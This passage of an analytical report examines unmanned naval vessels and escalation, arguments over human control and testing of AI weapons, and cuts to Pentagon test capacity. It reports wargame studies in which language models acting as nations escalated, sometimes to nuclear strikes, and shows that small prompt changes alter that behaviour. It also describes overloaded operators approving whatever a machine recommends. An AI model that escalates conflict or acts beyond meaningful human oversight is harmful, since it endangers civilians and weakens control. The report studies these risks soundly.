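The best evidence for the officers' view comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, whose members acted as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of a US ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

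None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, several players on these teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

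Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis. Still, if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is only 1 in 35. He also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

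Both experiments measured how Americans with military backgrounds would react to one loss. They did not test for moral hazard, in which a government sends a drone somewhere it would not send a pilot. Lin-Greenberg ran another wargame on the opponent's choice, and it indicated that players are more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation. Drones may therefore cause more clashes but make each one less dangerous, and the experiments do not establish which effect is larger.

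Panter knew of this research and gave several reasons not to apply it directly to ships. Unmanned ships were decades behind drone aircraft in sophistication, might have hidden crews and would stay out much longer. Many would also be scouts, which an enemy would want to destroy at the start of a war to blind the fleet. This last difference matters most, because the Predator in the wargame was old and easy to replace. Lin-Greenberg himself expects a stronger response when repeated attacks on drones seriously weaken a country's forces, so the two men disagree less than they appear to.

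### Evidence since 2023

Tracy considers Panter's findings valuable but inconclusive, and tries to supply the real examples they lack. Besides the Reaper and Global Hawk cases, he cites a clash that began on February 10, 2018, when an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened. Tracy believes all three cases confirm that drones create moral hazard.

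They do so only weakly. Tracy infers what the Russian and Iranian commanders were thinking, and the Reaper's loss led to no military retaliation. In the 2018 case, Israel bombed an airbase over a drone, which counts against the officers, but it widened its attacks after losing a crewed jet. Lin-Greenberg offers a closer comparison. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

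All of these cases involve aircraft. The older incidents at sea are mostly captures. In 2016 China took an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, while the United States insisted that it was a vessel with sovereign immunity. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary from an American research organisation, uses the dispute to show how countries without shared rules could cross each other's limits by mistake. CNA also found that unmanned systems can reduce the risk of escalation, since commanders may be more patient when no lives are at risk. Baker argues that gaps in maritime law let countries misuse unmanned vessels with few consequences, and that these countries may then misjudge how their opponents will respond. She presents this as a hypothesis and does not claim that escalation is inevitable.

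Ukraine's sea drones have provided some evidence from open war. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that destroying one matters far less politically than attacking a crewed ship, so repeated fights become routine. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, but it also means a conflict can continue at a low level for a long time.

The conflict with Iran in 2026 is the first in which unmanned vessels have played a large public part in American operations. In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards captured an American underwater drone. According to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*, US Central Command said the drone was an older model that had malfunctioned and had collected no sensitive data. If that is accurate, the Navy had followed Panter's advice about equipment that an enemy might seize. Iran had seized American Saildrone surveillance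 boats at least twice in 2022 and returned them under pressure from US forces.

A more ambiguous case followed in December, when the Guards claimed to have hacked the controls of a Corsair drone boat and steered it onto the Iranian shore. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) calls this unlikely because the control link would be heavily encrypted, and says a breakdown or physical capture is more probable. Panter had predicted this kind of uncertainty. A breakdown would be an ordinary maintenance problem, but a successful hack could put every other Corsair at risk.

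His concern about hidden crews now extends to rescued passengers on the same boats. In June, a Corsair picked up American airmen who had come down in the water, and another rescue followed in December. An Iranian gunner who saw either boat on its way back could easily have thought it was empty. On July 13, three Corsairs carried explosives in an attack on a submarine depot at Bandar Abbas, so an adversary can no longer assume that a small American drone boat is only a scout.

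The United States has also been quick to destroy Iran's unmanned vessels. Arab News' *US says it destroyed Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026) reported one strike on November 30, and Schuler's *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (2026) reported another on December 4. These incidents reveal little about how a war might begin, because the two countries were already in conflict.

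Panter wrote in April 2023 that "Everything remains a projection", because no navy had used unmanned vessels in large enough numbers or for long enough to provide evidence. The use of small boats in the Gulf and the Black Sea has since provided it, but there is still no public case of the dangers he considered most serious, which were a cyberattack that spreads through a fleet and sensors that expose a nuclear power's submarines.

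## 2024 to 2026: Human control and the testing of AI weapons

In 2023 Panter expected people to exercise much of their judgment over unmanned vessels before a battle and from far away. In 2024 he and Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist who studies software testing, took this idea further. They argued that people will often be unable to control autonomous weapons once fighting starts, so militaries have to establish beforehand that the weapons can be trusted.

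Elbaum is a professor at the University of Virginia, where he helped found the Lab for Engineering Safe Software. Two professional societies made him a fellow for his work on analysing and testing robotic and other changing systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Elbaum*. He co-founded a company that makes payloads for drones. He spent ten months as technologist in residence at the Council, where Panter was a fellow. The Council lists two pieces by the pair, an essay on weapons and an experiment with language models.

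### The argument against relying on human control

In *AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control*, a December essay in Foreign Affairs, Elbaum and Panter (2024) disputed the belief that a person supervising an autonomous weapon will stop it from killing indiscriminately. They argued that the models are often too complex for even the best-trained operators to supervise, and that every proposed use involves a massive scale, with more data and speed than a person can follow. Judging a machine's advice is hard even in normal conditions, and harder in combat, where people are under severe stress, have little time and may lose contact with each other. They concluded that militaries should build trust in their models in peacetime and then "let them function without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts".

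Elbaum later added, in the University of Virginia's *My sabbatical at CFR*, that democracies that believe in wartime control could lose ground to less scrupulous adversaries. He therefore wants governments to build human input and values into the weapons before a war, while they can decide without duress.

The point about complexity is weak by itself. An officer can look at the picture and see a fishing boat without understanding how a program recognises a destroyer. But the officer needs the picture and enough time to look at it, and jamming can block the picture while a fast missile can leave no time.

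The strength of the essay's argument about scale depends on the task. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Maven, a targeting system that included Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. Reviewing 5,000 targets, which Maven's managers say it has since handled in a day, would take about 208 people. A large headquarters could find them if its commanders thought the work important enough, so hurried review in a planned air campaign is partly a staffing decision. The essay's argument is much stronger for a ship under missile attack or a group of drone boats whose link has failed, because extra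 staff would not help in those cases.

Even if people cannot control a weapon in battle, that does not mean a military should trust it. The military could choose not to deploy the weapon, or use it only in waters where no civilians sail. Trusting the weapon makes sense only if testing can show that it is reliable.

### How to test a weapon that learns from data

When older automated weapons failed, investigators could usually work out why. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), nobody can reliably predict how machine-learning systems will behave in conditions unlike those in their training data.

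To be 95 percent confident that a program mistakes a merchant ship for a warship less than once in 1,000 encounters, the Navy would need to test it in about 3,000 independent encounters without a single mistake. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* encounters without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.001, this chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3,000.

Even 3,000 error-free test encounters may not be enough, because the enemy will use decoys, disguises and jamming to make the war unlike the tests. If engineers retrain the program to cope with a new decoy, its behaviour may change in other situations, so the earlier 3,000 encounters become weaker evidence of how it will perform.

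The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes its general approach in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office wants ordinary users to test the version of the weapon that troops will receive, on realistic missions against realistic threats. Testers use statistics to plan the trials so that they learn as much as possible from a limited number. They cannot stage every kind of battle, so they also use simulations, which they must check against physical tests.

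Self-driving cars show why simulation is not enough for machine learning. In March 2023 a car from the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear section. Companies also had to collect data on real roads to learn how often their cars brake for objects that do not exist. M. L. Cummings, the George Mason University engineering professor mentioned earlier, describes both problems and wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI weapons, because developers who rely only on simulation could miss catastrophic faults.

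The people who use a weapon need testing as well. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades, but Kane and Chaudhry explain that its crews had learned to trust it and had no way to question its sensor readings. Shoker and Dorsey therefore argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluators should test the model, data, screens, operators and commanders together, at the speed of a real operation.

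Tests of this kind could also check the essay's main premise. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* proposes "uplift" studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. In a variant, researchers could put known mistakes into a queue of proposed targets and count the mistakes officers caught when given 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes per target. If officers caught most of them at a pace a war would allow, they would have real control over that task. If they caught few, a rule requiring their approval would offer little protection.

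### Cummings's objection

Cummings makes the sharpest criticism of the essay in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. She cites Elbaum and Panter as an example of growing enthusiasm for AI among "policy pundits with no AI technical background" and calls their statements "wildly optimistic". She wants to ban generative AI from all weapon control until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate, or produce false information.

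Some of Cummings's criticism is unfair. Her description fits Panter, a political scientist, but not Elbaum, whose field is the testing of robotic software. She also quotes the essay as recommending that militaries let "[AI]" function without excessive intervention. Panter and Elbaum wrote "them", meaning models for autonomous weapons, and in the same sentence they recommend that militaries build trust in those models first. Cummings also objects to their remark that human control is "often more nominal than real", though she largely agrees with it. She writes that missions with weapons move too fast for remote oversight and that overloaded operators tend to approve whatever the machine recommends.

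Cummings's proposed ban would also not cover most of the "contemporary autonomous weapons" whose models Elbaum and Panter were writing about. By her own account, today's drones run on conventional automation and older kinds of machine learning, such as image recognition, and there is no public data on generative AI in weapons.

But Cummings doubts that those older kinds of AI are safe without supervision either, and this part of her argument applies to the essay. She divides the reasoning a task requires into four levels: skill, rules, knowledge and expertise. Machines reliably handle tasks that take skill, such as keeping a drone steady in flight, and tasks that take rules, such as photographing a set area. Knowledge is needed when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when the uncertainty is greatest. Cummings thinks no current drone can manage either. For example, the Reaper that Russian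 fighters damaged over the Black Sea in 2023 had no rule for protecting itself, and the delay on its link kept its operators from stepping in.

Her example of expertise is a factory that the United States bombed in Iraq in 1991. A sign outside identified it in English as a baby milk plant, but American officials said it made biological weapons. Whoever ordered the strike had to consider the plant's history, whether Iraq could have converted it and whether the sign was a trick. People still disagree about whether the factory was a legitimate target. Such disagreement is a serious problem for peacetime testing, because testers cannot grade a program's answer when they do not agree on the right one. They can check whether a program correctly identified an incoming missile, so the essay's plan is much more plausible for missile defence than for choosing targets among civilians.

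Her evidence against generative AI is less persuasive. Much of it concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model that produced a successful plan in only about 12 percent of attempts in one study. Current models reason and plan far better. She also writes that neural networks give a different output every time, even for the same input, but an image recogniser whose internal numbers are fixed will normally give the same answer to the same picture.

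Cummings, Elbaum and Panter all want much more testing. In the 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings asked whether to require meaningful human control or meaningful human certification, and certification is close to what the essay recommends. In February 2026 she called for strict governance and testing of AI weapons "rather than outright bans". She differs from Elbaum and Panter on how long to wait. She notes that the US military spent 30 years developing modern drones before first deploying them in 1995, and that generative AI has had no such period. Elbaum and Panter worry more about what adversaries will do in the meantime. That worry can lead to poor testing, because states that feel threatened by a rival's AI weapons may hurry to deploy their own, as *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns.

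### The experiment with language models

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, examined the use of language models for military advice rather than in weapons. A staff officer might, for example, give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it how to deter an attack. Earlier research suggested that this was dangerous. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play wargames. In each game, a single model ran eight fictional nations, and each nation chose daily from 27 possible actions for 14 days. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes with nuclear weapons.

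Elbaum and Panter tested whether a user without technical training could prevent this. They repeated the wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, using only the neutral scenario, which begins without an invasion or cyberattack. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran the game ten times for each setting.

They first varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and its internal score for one is 1 point higher than for the other. At a temperature of 1, it picks the higher-scoring word 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 percent of the time, and at 0.01 practically always.

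They also tried three short additions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One summarised research on escalation. Another asked the model to write private notes on how to pursue its goals without provoking unwanted responses, and a third asked for notes on how to de-escalate.

| Setting | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
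| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Notes on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation notes and the lowest temperature each cut violent actions by more than 80 percent. Over the ten games, the nations took roughly six nuclear actions with the original settings and none with the de-escalation notes. They still escalated under both changes, but by the last day their average score was 6.5 with the notes and 6.7 at the lowest temperature, compared with 11.1 with the original settings.

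Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their experiment shows that users can easily change a model's behaviour. However, lowering the temperature only makes a model stick more closely to its first choice. This helped because Mistral's first choices were fairly mild, but it would make an aggressive model more consistently aggressive. Elbaum and Panter themselves cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models differed widely in how much they escalated even at a temperature of zero.

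The success of the de-escalation notes is also only partly reassuring, because a model that becomes peaceful when asked to think about peace might become warlike just as easily. The scoring also did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a government that gave in to every threat would have scored very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge this and add that escalation is sometimes the right choice.

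They tested only one model, which they chose because it had little safety training and would probably be hard to restrain. Newer models have since replaced it and all five models in the 2024 study, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would behave. The sensitivity to wording matters more for testing. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve a model's escalation score, a test result applies only to the exact prompt and settings the testers used, and a user can change both in seconds.

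### Whether American testing is good enough

The Pentagon cannot currently do the testing that the essay calls for, and its main independent test office, DOT&E, has lost much of its capacity since the essay appeared. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the officials who buy them. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he described the lost functions as redundant or not required by law, said they slowed the delivery of weapons, and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that the order affected between 100 and 200 contractors.

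GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Most of the restored positions went to space and cyber testing. The naval section fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended.

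The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case. Staff also feared that the services would avoid some tests by buying weapons through a fast-track route. According to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026.

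DOT&E kept working. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it approved 87 test plans and judged 16 of 26 sets of tests fully adequate, about the usual share. Most of that year came before the cuts, so these results are weak evidence of their effect. The office found only 4 of 11 systems fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The numbers are small, but they illustrate that honest testing often ends with a weapon failing. The office also called for new test environments where several unmanned systems can operate together, with enough radio spectrum and enough instruments to record the results.

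Testing is weakest for the newest AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry, who want both wider use of AI and more testing, find that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required, and that the department relies on tests from the companies selling it. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

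The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In October, Eisner reported a GAO finding that military AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI (2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

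Elbaum and Panter wanted militaries to build trust before a war, but the United States used Maven against Iran when the latest public figures on its accuracy were from 2024. That year, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It may well have improved since then. Maven only recommends targets, so people could still reject its mistakes, but Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.
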